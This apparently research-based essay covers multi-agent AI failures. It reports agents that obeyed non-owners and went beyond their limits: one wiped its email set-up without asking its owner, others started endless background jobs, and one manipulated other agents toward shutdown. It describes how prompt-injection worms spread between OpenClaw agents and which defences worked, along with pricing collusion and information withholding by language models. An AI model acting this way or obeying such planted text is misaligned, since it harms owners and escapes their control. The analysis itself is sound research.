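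Once the text was in an agent's files, no agent removed it in any of 90 trials with five restarts each, so recovery depends on the owners. Suppose they clean half of all infected agents every round, which is optimistic. With five contacts per round and Kimi-K2.5's success rate, 100 infected agents become 300, and cleaning leaves 150, so the outbreak still grows. With one contact per round and the average success rate of 63%, 100 infected agents become 163, and cleaning leaves about 82, so the outbreak dies out.

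Zhang and colleagues' projections for the whole OpenClaw population are much less certain than their success rates. The researchers assume that every agent has the same number of contacts, which leaves out hubs and isolated groups. They also expect real outbreaks to be slower, because real chats are full of other messages and people may notice an odd request. When agents had to retype the text, it became vaguer with each copy, and chains averaged only 3.0 agents out of a possible 5. When agents instead passed on an add-on, which was copied unchanged, the average was 4.8.

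The tested defences differed greatly in strength, and written warnings in the agents' instructions helped only partly. In the four models tested, attacks succeeded 65% of the time with no warning, 55% with a general call for caution and 53% with an added rule to treat outside content as data. They still succeeded 37% of the time when the agent was explicitly told never to change its own files at a stranger's request. At that rate, an infected agent that contacts five others per round would cause about 1.9 new infections per round.

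Restricting which commands the agents could run stopped the harmful tasks completely, but 70% of agents still passed the text on. Only a sandbox, which keeps everything an agent does in a temporary space and deletes it afterwards, reduced the rate at all three stages to zero. This protection comes from how a sandbox works and doesn't depend on the model's judgement. However, the agent also loses any useful changes to its own files. Such a sandbox probably wouldn't stop an attack like Morris II, which spreads through an email archive and doesn't need to change the agent's files.

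OpenClaw already had this sandbox as an option, but none of the 82 readable configuration files that people had published on the code-sharing site GitHub turned it on. People who publish their settings may not be typical users, but most of these files did require a login to reach the agent, so their owners had evidently thought about security. A login doesn't protect the agent from text it reads in a chat it has already joined.

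Cohen and colleagues built a filter that detects copying by comparing a model's output with its input and raising an alarm if they are too similar. In their tests, it caught every worm and raised a false alarm on 1.5% of harmless messages. Lee and Tiwari labelled every message written by an agent so that the next agent wouldn't mistake it for a user's request. The label wasn't enough by itself but worked well when combined with other defences.

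### Two weeks of Agents of Chaos

In early 2026, Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents in a much less orderly setting and gave each its own virtual computer. The agents could use email and the chat service Discord, run commands, and rewrite their own instructions. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, while Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave. The aim was to find out which failures can happen, so the results don't measure how often they do.

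**A conversation of at least nine days**

One of the researchers, who didn't own the agents, tried four times to trap them in an endless task. The first attempt failed because Ash checked its files for changes, found none and stopped. In the second, Ash started two background programs that would run forever and reported that the set-up was complete. The third was a chat with Flux about their recent projects. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second Flux and began posting its source code to compare itself with it. Flux sorted out the confusion after about six minutes.

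In the fourth attempt, the researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They kept doing so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. That is a small amount, fewer than 7,000 a day, and the agents were doing what they had been told to do. It is more worrying that they followed instructions from someone who wasn't their owner. They also went beyond the request by designing a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux set up a recurring job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

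**An outsider could edit the rules an agent followed.** Another researcher suggested to Ash that they write a constitution for the chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the document and later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in certain ways. When reminded of one of these holidays, Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned.

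Ash then gave Jarvis the link and explained the constitution's purpose. The case report is inconsistent about whether other agents had asked about the constitution or Ash shared the link unprompted. Either way, the researcher had not told Ash to spread the document, so the attack reached a second agent without any text telling agents to copy it. The case report doesn't record any harmful act by Jarvis as a result, so this was a single transmission rather than an outbreak.

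One agent did resist a more obvious attempt, in which a researcher asked it to broadcast an official-looking update with hidden instructions for other agents. The agent decoded the instructions, recognised them as an attempt to steal data and refused. The constitution may have worked because it was introduced as a friendly joint project and its harmful rules came later.

**Two agents relied on the same flawed check.** A researcher posing as Andy, the owner of the agents Doug and Mira, emailed them to say that an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking Andy's Discord account whether it was still Andy. An impostor in control of that account would also have said yes. The agents then congratulated each other on reaching the same conclusion, although their agreement added no evidence because both had relied on the same account.

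The claim was a provocation, but nobody had asked the agents to back each other up. Their conversations could also spread good habits. A researcher had asked both of them to move a file, and Doug refused while Mira complied. After a routine reminder from Andy to check their email, they posted summaries of their work. Doug noticed the pattern in the requests and warned Mira that it looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira agreed to stop complying with such requests. Nothing besides Andy's reminder had prompted this exchange.

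In the harmful cases, a person supplied the bad instruction or false claim, and the agents carried it further on their own, for example by setting up a permanent background job, sharing a link or reassuring each other. An attacker who can count on this doesn't need a carefully built self-copying text. But twenty researchers were trying to break six agents, which is much more hostility than most agents will face, and some failures were due in large part to an experimental set-up that placed almost no restrictions on the agents.

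### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reproduces the site's homepage, which lists more than 2.8 million agents and 12 million comments. The site seems well suited to spreading harmful instructions because so many agents read one another's posts.

*When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people bypassed the site's check that users are agents, then posted large amounts of spam and text with embedded prompt injections. These posts confirm that attackers tried, but for an outbreak, agents would have to obey an instruction and then pass it on to more than one other agent on average.

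The agents on the site are also less independent than the name suggests. Their owners write the files that set their beliefs, personality and posting habits, although some owners give their agents more freedom than others. A harmful post may therefore come from an agent doing what its owner configured it to do, and readers usually can't tell.

Shapira and colleagues document a smaller, apparently unplanned incident. A researcher had emailed Ash a made-up password and asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own email set-up instead, with the researcher's approval but without asking its owner. The message stayed on the mail provider's server. The next day, at its owner's request, Ash posted about the events on Moltbook. Another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials, although the researcher had asked for the deletion.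 The accusation spread as a command might, from one agent's post to another agent's record.

### A hostile outsider and willing carriers

In a self-spreading attack, the hostile goal may belong to one person who sends one message. The agents that relay it aren't in conflict with anyone, so bringing their goals closer together would change nothing. Agreement would have prevented the attack only if it included the attacker. Full competence would usually have prevented it too, since a competent agent wouldn't rewrite its own instructions because a stranger in a chat told it to. By the two test questions, these attacks resemble the defeats of KataGo, because either change would be enough but only greater competence is practical.

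Even a competent agent can't determine by reasoning alone whether a message really comes from an owner who is locked out of every account, because an honest owner and a clever impostor might write the same words. Doug and Mira would have needed a way to identify the owner that didn't depend on those accounts, and people would have to provide it.

Greater agreement among the agents could help harmful instructions spread, because agents that share a goal have good reason to take one another's advice, as Mira did when Doug taught it how to download research papers. An agent that ignored all instructions from other agents would be immune to this kind of attack but useless in a team.

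The owners' interests may also conflict mildly. Restricting an agent's commands protects its owner's computer, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests most agents with this restriction still passed the harmful text to others. An owner who sees no damage has little reason to look for the infection or accept the inconvenience of a sandbox, even if every owner would benefit from everyone using one. If the owners' interests do conflict in this way, better agents would reduce the problem, but rules that make owners partly liable for infecting others might also help.

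## Pricing algorithms that raise prices together

The biology textbook whose price reached $24 million on Amazon was *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on how fruit flies develop. In spring 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two sellers each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy, while used copies started at $35.54. Eisen (2011) followed the prices for about a week and explained them in a blog post, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

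Once a day, the program of a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268.

Eight such rounds take bordeebook's price from $3,536,675.57 at the end of the second day to about $23.7 million, its peak on 18 April. At that rate, a book that started at $100 would reach that peak in about 52 days. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97.

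Neither seller seems to have wanted this. Eisen supposes that profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. He guesses that bordeebook had no copy and relied on its better customer ratings to attract buyers. It would then have to buy the book from another seller to fill an order, so it needed a price well above profnath's. Each rule makes sense if the rival's price doesn't change, but together they formed a reinforcing loop, like the selling program and the high-frequency traders in the Flash Crash. If bordeebook had used a factor below about 1.0017, the product of the two factors would have been less than 1 and the rules would have pushed prices down.

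A simple price cap would have prevented the problem. Pricing programs are a harder problem for customers when they settle on prices people are willing to pay.

### How rivals can keep prices high without an agreement

Firms that agree to keep prices high form a cartel, which is illegal in most countries. In tacit collusion, firms never discuss their prices, but each keeps its price high because it expects the others to respond to a cut by cutting theirs.

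Suppose two firms sell the same product and evenly split the monopoly profit M, the most they could earn together in one period, so each earns M/2. A firm that charges slightly less than its rival takes all the customers and earns almost M, but only once, because the rival then lowers its price to cost forever and neither firm makes a profit again. Economists call the rival's strategy a grim-trigger strategy.

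Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. Keeping the price high is worth

M/2 + δM/2 + δ²M/2 + … = M / [2(1 − δ)].

Cutting it is worth M. The high price therefore holds if M / [2(1 − δ)] ≥ M, which simplifies to

δ ≥ ½.

This means each firm must value next period's profit at least half as much as today's. With more firms, each gives up more by sharing, so the condition for n firms is δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

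The same reasoning works if a cheater wins only some of the customers and the punishment leaves some profit. Let C be a firm's profit per period when both keep prices high, D its profit when it alone cuts its price, and P its profit during the punishment. The firms can keep prices high if δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P). For the two petrol stations with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, C is 3, D is 5 and P is 1, so the threshold is again ½. Both stations would cut their prices in a single round, but they may keep them high if they expect many more rounds.

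The condition is stricter when rivals respond slowly to a price cut. If they take k periods, δᵏ rather than δ must reach the threshold. Two firms that value next year's profit at 91% of this year's could still deter a cut that went unanswered for seven years, since 0.91⁷ is about 0.52. Ten such firms would have to respond within about a year. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, argue that pricing software makes collusion easier because it detects and answers price cuts quickly. The calculation above implies that speed should matter most in markets with many sellers.

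Meeting the condition doesn't make collusion inevitable. Two patient firms can also compete forever, because the best reply to a rival that always charges a low price is to charge a low price too. To collude, they have to settle on the same high price without talking, and economists long thought that firms would usually fail to do this.

### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs could raise prices together. They simulated two firms selling similar but not identical products that cost 1 per unit. Firms that met only once would charge about 1.47, the competitive price, while a monopolist who owned both would charge about 1.92.

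Each firm used Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error. The program could choose among 15 prices and remembered both firms' prices from the previous period. That gave it 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations, and it kept an estimate of the long-run profit from each price in each situation, 3,375 estimates in all. After charging price a in situation s, earning profit π and arriving in situation s′, it updated one of them:

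new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × highest Q in s′].

The learning rate α determines how much weight the latest experience gets. In the main experiment α was 0.15, so each update gave the old estimate 85% of the weight. The discount factor δ was 0.95, well above the threshold of about 0.40 for grim-trigger collusion in this market.

The programs also had to try prices that looked unattractive in order to discover better ones. They chose at random at first, and the probability of a random choice fell over time, to 67% after 100,000 periods and about 2% after a million. They were not programmed to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices.

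Calvano and colleagues measured success by the profit gain, which is 0% when the firms earn the competitive profit and 100% when they earn the monopoly profit. The average gain was between 70% and 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration settings, and 85% in the main experiment. It fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four, though the programs also had many more estimates to learn in larger markets.

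To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for one period after the learning had finished. The other program retaliated by cutting its own price, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54, whatever the size of the first cut. Both then raised their prices step by step, and in most cases they returned to their original prices after five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and the program that made it typically lost 3–4% of its discounted profits.

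None of the programs learned a grim trigger, the strategy of answering a single price cut with low prices forever. Calvano and colleagues explain that a program using it would have ended up in a permanent price war, because its rival was bound to try a low price at random eventually.

### High prices without a strategy

High prices alone don't prove that programs have learned to punish each other for cutting prices. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) describes two definitions of collusion. The economist Joseph Harrington reserves the word for strategies that reward a firm for keeping its price high and punish it for lowering it. Abada and colleagues reply that the high price itself harms consumers, however the program arrived at it. Many researchers now use the broader definition. For example, *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) counts it as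 collusion when independent programs merely learn to charge more than the competitive price.

Under the broader definition, programs can "collude" because they learn badly. For example, a program might estimate demand without accounting for its competitor. If both firms happen to raise their prices together, each loses few customers, and the program wrongly estimates that price barely affects demand.

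The petrol stations show another way prices can rise together. Suppose two programs tend to change their prices at the same time. Each then earns 3 when both prices are high and 1 when both are low, so it learns that a high price is better. A program could earn 5 by cutting its price alone, but this seldom happens, so it keeps its price high even though it has never learned that the other would punish a cut.

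In Banchio and Mantegazza's model, from *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), two programs' estimates become statistically linked, which they call spontaneous coupling, and the programs periodically settle on actions more profitable than those of the one-round equilibrium. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning firms can also sustain high prices through what it calls naive collusion, which involves no punishment.

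Firms can reach collusive prices even if they cannot plan ahead. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) models two firms that maximise only their immediate profit and estimate demand with standard statistical methods. Their prices converge to the competitive level in the long run, but before then both firms repeatedly jump to collusive prices and then undercut each other until prices are competitive again.

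If poor learning is the cause, programs that learn better should compete. *Learning to Charge More* cites a study by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes that supports this. Their programs kept prices near the monopoly level when they learned only from the prices they had charged. When the programs also calculated what they would have earned at other prices, they priced competitively. In the petrol-station example, such a program would have calculated the profit of 5 without having to find it by chance. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) proves that certain learning algorithms will never learn to collude.

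This makes it hard to predict how greater competence will affect prices. A program that learns better may discover that undercutting its rival is profitable and lower its price. An even better learner may discover that the rival will retaliate, and raise its price again.

### Tests that tell the two apart

Researchers can change one condition at a time in a simulation and compare the result with what each explanation predicts.

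| Test | If programs have learned to punish cuts | If programs have failed to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Force one program to cut its price | The rival retaliates and the cut doesn't pay | The cut pays |
| Remove memory of past prices | Prices fall to the competitive level | Prices can stay high |
| Make programs care only about immediate profit | Prices fall to the competitive level | Prices can stay high |
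| Let programs learn for longer | High prices survive | Prices fall |

A program that has no record of past prices can't punish a price cut. When Calvano and colleagues removed the programs' memory, the profit gain fell to little more than they would have earned by rounding the competitive price up to the next price on their list. When the researchers lowered δ, the weight the programs give to future profits, to 0.35, the gain fell to 16%, of which rounding could account for about 12 percentage points. The gain rose slightly as δ fell further. The theory doesn't predict this rise, and the researchers attribute it to a side effect on learning.

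In an earlier Q-learning experiment that failed the same test, Waltman and Kaymak had firms choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. The firms held back output, which keeps prices high. They held back even more when they were short-sighted and had no memory. Calvano and colleagues cite this as a sign that the firms had failed to find the best strategy.

**Forcing a price cut** is the most direct of the tests, but *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025), which repeats it, questions whether the return to high prices shows a collusive strategy. The programs may only have learned to return to their usual price after any disturbance. They also seemed to have learned how to respond when a rival lowered its price but not when it raised it.

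Calvano and colleagues offer some evidence against a purely mechanical return. After a small forced cut, both programs' prices fell further before recovering. A system merely drifting back to its resting point would not be expected to move further away first. The cut can also be unprofitable even if the programs don't understand what they are doing. An automatic reaction that deters price cuts keeps prices high for customers just as a deliberate threat would.

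In the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, profit gains tended to be highest when the pricing programs explored a lot and gave past experience plenty of weight, although very extensive exploration eventually lowered the gain. Under these conditions, both programs were also more likely to be playing a best reply to each other, which counts against the idea that they had simply stopped learning too soon.

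*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* reports the opposite of what Abada and colleagues found. Their Q-learning programs didn't collude when they explored enough, which could mean the collusion in other experiments was a mistake. But if a rival keeps choosing prices at random, punishing it has no effect on what it does next, so heavy exploration can also prevent genuine collusion. Varying the amount of exploration therefore distinguishes the two explanations less clearly than forcing a price cut does.

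Calvano and colleagues also paired each trained program with one it had not trained with. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of what a program had learned worked only with its original partner. The new pairs then learned to keep prices high in less than a tenth of the original time, though not quite as high as before. This test is better evidence about whether firms could train programs in advance than about whether the programs collude, because human colluders would also need time to get used to a new competitor.

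Critics including den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel also object that this kind of learning takes too long to matter in practice. Q-learning typically needs around a million periods in this market, which is about 114 years if prices change every hour.

Frick's *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) addresses the delay with a newer method, soft actor-critic. A neural network replaces the list of separate estimates, so what the program learns about one price also changes its estimates for similar prices. These programs could reach high prices within about 50,000 periods, or nearly six years at one price an hour. In 36% of the cases tested, the programs learned to punish a one-period price cut enough to make it unprofitable. In the rest, a cut was profitable, but the gain was typically only hundredths of a per cent.

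Most of Frick's cases were not collusion by the strict definition, but they may still matter in a real market, because a firm has little reason to replace a pricing program to gain a few hundredths of a per cent. Frick used the same simple market as Calvano and colleagues, without random demand or new competitors. When Calvano and colleagues let another firm enter and leave at random, the profit gain fell below 60% and cutting the price was profitable much more often.

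### Petrol stations in Germany

Evidence from real markets is scarcer because firms rarely disclose how they set prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations, which must report every price change to a public database. Software that learns from sales and competitors' prices became widely available to them in 2017.

The researchers could not see which stations had bought the pricing software, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Clark and Ershov explain that they tracked four measures: how many times a day the station changed its prices, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how its prices reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. If a station's largest changes in at least two of these measures fell within four weeks of each other, they counted it as an adopter. About 20% of stations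 met this test, most of them in summer 2017.

Comparing adopters directly with other stations could mislead, since a well-run station might both buy the software and earn more. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a proxy for the decision at its headquarters. That decision affects whether a station gets the software but shouldn't depend on who manages that station.

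By this method, adopting the software raised margins, the difference between a station's selling price and the wholesale price, by about 15%. Stations without a local competitor saw no increase, though they should have if the software merely predicted demand better. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it, and then by almost 40%.

In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) estimated that margins in two-station areas rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or 38%, starting only about a year after both stations had adopted. The stations also became quicker to match each other's price cuts, but not each other's increases. Both findings are consistent with programs that learn to punish cuts. The draft used three signs of adoption instead of four, classified about 30% of stations as adopters, and estimated the overall rise in margins at 9% instead of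 15%. The overall figure evidently depends on how one identifies adopters, but the result for areas where every station adopted barely changed between versions.

The study makes a good case that the software weakened competition, but nobody could make a station cut its price to observe the effect. Competing stations may also have used the same software. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted a program from one supplier, a2i Systems. If rivals share a supplier, prices could rise because of how the supplier designed the program or used their data, even if no program learned to collude. Assad and colleagues knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or petrol brand they mention.

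### Language models that avoid price wars

Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of periods to learn a market, because their training data already includes a great deal about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each run lasted 300 periods. Each period, each model received up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written to itself. The instructions were to maximise its user's long-run profit. They didn't mention collusion or that the competitor was also an AI system.

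The researchers compared two versions of the instructions in 21 runs each. One repeated that the model should not do anything to undermine profitability. The other stated that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Prices exceeded the competitive level with both versions, but the first led to clearly higher prices and total profits close to a monopolist's. The models could already state that lower prices sell more when the researchers asked them, so the second version probably worked by emphasizing that fact.

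Fish and colleagues searched the models' written plans to find out why the models avoided cutting prices. Of more than 88,000 sentences, only 239 mentioned a price war, and nearly all of those were about avoiding one. So few mentions can't explain much by themselves. The researchers then returned to early points in the runs, replaced a model's plans with one of three such sentences, and let it choose a price again. The model set substantially higher prices than before. Concern about price wars can therefore raise prices when it appears, but it's unclear from this test how much of the original increase it caused.

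The models also tended to lower their prices after a competitor did, and the reaction faded over several periods, much like the punishments in the Q-learning experiment. Yet some pairs charged more than a monopolist would, which reduces both firms' profits, so at least some of the high prices were mistakes. The latest version of the paper, from August 2026, reports that the main results also hold with GPT-5.2, so they aren't limited to older models.

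Language models can also avoid competing on price by dividing up a market. *Institutional AI*, the paper on simulated markets, describes earlier work in which firms run by language models sold several products and came to specialise in different ones without communicating directly. It also cites a 2026 study by Affonso in which a shopping platform and its sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping assistants, which left customers worse off even though the platform and sellers had made no agreement.

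Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI. They also cite Adams and colleagues (2026), who found that firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than other firms. That research concerns AI pricing in general and doesn't show that the programs colluded.

### Liability and remedies

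Competition law in most countries targets agreements between firms. According to Clark and Ershov, a firm that independently adopts pricing software would therefore not break the law in most jurisdictions, even if the software learned to collude tacitly. *Learning to Charge More* notes that the US court cases on algorithmic pricing up to 2025 rested on an alleged agreement. In more than 20 lawsuits filed in 2022 and 2023, for example, plaintiffs accused landlords of coordinating rents through software from RealPage. Cases like these concern the use of a common supplier and don't settle how the law treats separate programs that learn to keep prices high.

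US officials have nevertheless warned companies not to blame their software. In a 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote, Daniel Glad, a senior criminal enforcement official at the US Justice Department, said, "'The model did it' is not compliance." He was talking about whether a company takes its legal duties seriously, a less demanding standard than liability for every high price a model reaches by itself.

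A law against learned collusion would need to define what it forbids. Harrington has proposed banning pricing rules that reward high prices and punish cuts. A regulator can look for these rules more easily in a program than in a manager's head. Calvano and colleagues suggest that courts and agencies could demand a company's program and test it in a simulation of its market, for instance by forcing a price cut. Because the programs they studied behaved so differently with unfamiliar opponents, such a test would probably have to include competitors' actual programs.

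This approach would miss naive collusion, since a program that never punishes anyone would pass. Banning high prices would catch it, but would also catch firms that have innocent reasons for charging them. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* warns that an outsider can't infer from collusive-looking prices that a firm's program has learned to collude. A possible compromise is the statistical audit described in *Learning to Charge More*, in which the regulator would use the data a program collects to check whether its prices are plausible without collusion.

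The right remedy also depends on the cause. If programs have learned to punish price cuts, hiding competitors' past prices from them should help, because they could no longer detect the cuts. But drivers in Germany use the same price data to find cheap petrol, so hiding it from everyone might do them more harm than good. Hiding the data also wouldn't stop programs from raising prices together if their estimates have become linked by accident. Those programs need to learn what they would have earned at other prices, and their owners may not want to fix a mistake that makes them money.

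Neither remedy fits language models well. Their pricing strategies aren't written in code that a regulator can inspect, and a few harmless-looking words in their instructions can change prices considerably. A list of forbidden phrases would be easy to get around, so a regulator would have to test how the models behave together.

If competitors get their pricing software from one company, regulators may do better to target the supplier than its customers. Clark and Ershov recommend that authorities first find out which petrol stations use which software. In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government on competition, suggested extending liability to outside suppliers if evidence of algorithmic collusion grew. It also suggested that a firm that had already broken competition law should have to prove that its software hadn't contributed to the violation. Such a rule would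 give companies a reason to test their software before any investigation.

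## Two experiments that separate unwillingness from inability

Forcing a pricing program to cut its price can show whether its rival has learned to retaliate. A similar question arises in teams of language models when an agent doesn't share information that a teammate needs. Transcripts like those Cemri and colleagues studied seldom show whether the agent was unwilling or unable to share. Two experiments test this by changing part of the situation and keeping the rest the same. In the newer one, ten agents can help each other for free. In the older one, five agents fish in the same lake, and each keeps the money from its own catch.

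### Ten agents that can help for free

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of a language model to work in an imaginary company for 20 rounds. The company has 100 pieces of information, such as regional sales figures, and each agent starts with about ten of them. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four particular pieces, most of which other agents hold. A public directory lists who has what. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit completed tasks any number of times. An agent that sends a piece keeps a copy.

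An agent earns $10,000 for each task it submits. It gains and loses nothing by sending information, so an agent that cared only about its own revenue would have no direct reason to share or refuse. The instructions, however, tell every agent to cooperate and maximise the revenue of the whole system. Yadav and colleagues call this mismatch between the instructions and the agent's own payoff the instruction–utility gap. Unlike a suspect in the prisoner's dilemma, who gains by confessing, an agent that refuses to help goes against its instructions without gaining anything directly.

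The best policy is to ask for every missing piece, answer every request truthfully, and submit a task as soon as all four pieces are there. A task then takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each should finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A program that followed this policy averaged 204, slightly more because copies of the pieces spread over time. The researchers use 204 as the optimum.

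### Automating requests or replies

To find out why teams fell short of the optimum, Yadav and colleagues took over one half of the exchange at a time:

- With automated requests, the system asks for every missing piece in every round. The agents only decide what to send and when to submit.
- With automated replies, the system truthfully answers every request. The agents only decide what to ask for and when to submit.

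When requests are automated, everyone has already asked for the right things, so the researchers infer that a team that does badly is withholding, delaying or falsifying information. They call this a failure of cooperation. When replies are automated, they infer that a team that does badly is poor at asking or submitting, which they call a failure of competence. They tested eight models from 2025, with five runs in each condition. The table shows completed tasks as a share of the optimum.

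| Model | No automation | Automated requests | Automated replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

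Gemini 2.5 Flash shares information willingly but is bad at requesting it. It completed about a quarter of the possible tasks when it had to make the requests itself, even though every request was guaranteed a reply, and 86% when the system made the requests for it. OpenAI's o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini show the opposite pattern. They did almost perfectly with automated replies but completed less than a fifth of the possible tasks with automated requests. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these three models fail mainly because they withhold information. All three are reasoning models from one company, so their failures may share a cause and shouldn't count as independent examples.

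Without automation, o3-mini completed three times as many tasks as the more capable o3. Across all eight models, the correlation between output and general capability, measured by users' ratings on the site Chatbot Arena, was only 0.16 (p = 0.71). With eight models, the data are compatible with any correlation from about −0.6 to 0.8, so they don't show that more capable models cooperate less, which the paper's title might suggest. Output is also a poor measure of cooperation alone, because it depends on both skill and willingness.

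### Withholding or overload?

The result for o3-mini doesn't fit the researchers' explanation well. If the model were simply unwilling to share, its output should have stayed the same or risen when the system took over the requests. Instead, it fell from 50.4% to 17.2%. The automated requests somehow changed the agents' behavior, possibly because the agents couldn't handle them.

Two measures in the paper's appendix help separate unwillingness from inability: truthful replies as a percentage of requests, and the share of tasks an agent submitted once it held all four pieces.

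| Model | Replies, no automation | Replies, automated requests | Submitted, no automation | Submitted, automated requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95% | 77% | 95% | 61% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45% | 65% | 95% | 71% |
| o3 | 60% | 62% | 45% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 94% | 68% | 93% |

When requests were automated, the three OpenAI models failed to submit between 29% and 57% of the tasks they could complete. Withholding can't explain this, because an agent that holds all the pieces needs nothing from anyone else and loses its own revenue by not submitting. The models knew how to submit, since they submitted practically every task they could when replies were automated instead. They apparently neglected this step when they also had to deal with other agents' requests, which looks more like overload or poor prioritising than refusal.

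A modest drop in replies can also greatly reduce the number of completed tasks, because each task needs four pieces. If each piece has a 95% chance of arriving, all four arrive about 80% of the time. At 77%, all four arrive only about 35% of the time. If the agents then submit 61% of the tasks they can complete, about 21% of tasks get done, which isn't far from the 17.2% that o3-mini achieved. The calculation is rough because agents can ask again and may already hold some of the pieces.

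GPT-5-mini's results are even harder to explain by withholding alone. When requests were automatic, it answered a larger share of them but completed only half as many tasks.

There are also reasons to doubt that overload fully explains the results. An agent starts with about a tenth of the information, so it lacks around seven of the pieces its two tasks require. Each agent therefore receives only about seven automated requests in the first round, although the number can grow as more agents hold copies. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled the same arrangement well. Even if the three OpenAI models had submitted every task they could, their output would have been only about 26% to 36% of the optimum.

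The reply rate is not very reliable. When the system answered every request automatically, the reported rate should have been 100%, but it ranged from 73% to 114%. Rates above 100% come from information nobody requested. Lower rates may come from duplicates, which the environment ignores, since an agent that asks three colleagues for the same piece of information needs only one reply. A low reply rate therefore doesn't always mean agents refused to help.

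Another appendix adds little support for overload. When the researchers doubled the number of agents to 20, the reported submission rate fell from 95% to 47% for o3-mini and from almost 100% to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But in every row, the figure for 20 agents equals the number of completed tasks divided by 400, the approximate maximum for a team of that size, so it appears to be a share of the optimum and not of completable tasks. As a share of the optimum, o3-mini's result fell only from 50% to 47%, and o3's hardly changed.

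Overload or neglect better explains the behavior of o3-mini, which answered nearly all requests when its colleagues wrote them. The evidence of withholding is stronger for o3, which left about 40% of requests unanswered in both conditions. But o3 also failed to submit more than half of the tasks it could have completed, so withholding alone does not explain its poor performance.

### Explicit rules and small payments

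Yadav and colleagues then tried to fix the teams. In one version, the instructions spelled out the best policy: request what you need, send what others request, and submit as soon as you can. In another, the sender received $1,000 for each piece it shared, a tenth of the value of a task. The explicit rules should help more if a model lacks skill, and the payment should help more if it is unwilling to share.

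The results for o3 fit that prediction. The rules raised its output by 83%, to 63 tasks, and the payment raised it by 191%, to 100 tasks. But GPT-5-mini and o3-mini, which the researchers also consider unwilling, gained more from the rules (99% and 25%) than from the payment (75% and 20%), though the gap for o3-mini is well within the uncertainty. Neither the rules nor the payment made a clear difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4, although both started well short of the optimum.

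A response to payment doesn't prove that o3 was pursuing its own revenue. Nobody else had to fund the bonus, so it apparently raised the revenue of the whole system. The agents had instructions to maximise that revenue, so an obedient agent would also have had a new reason to share. The payment may also have helped by drawing attention to sharing. A cleaner test would have the recipient pay the sender $1,000 for each piece, which would leave the system's revenue unchanged.

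o3 also improved in an unexpected way. With the payment, its reply rate rose only from 60% to 69%, while the share of completable tasks it submitted rose from 45% to 77%, even though it received no extra pay for submitting. Perhaps its dealings with other agents became simpler once every agent had a reason to share, which let it focus more on finishing tasks.

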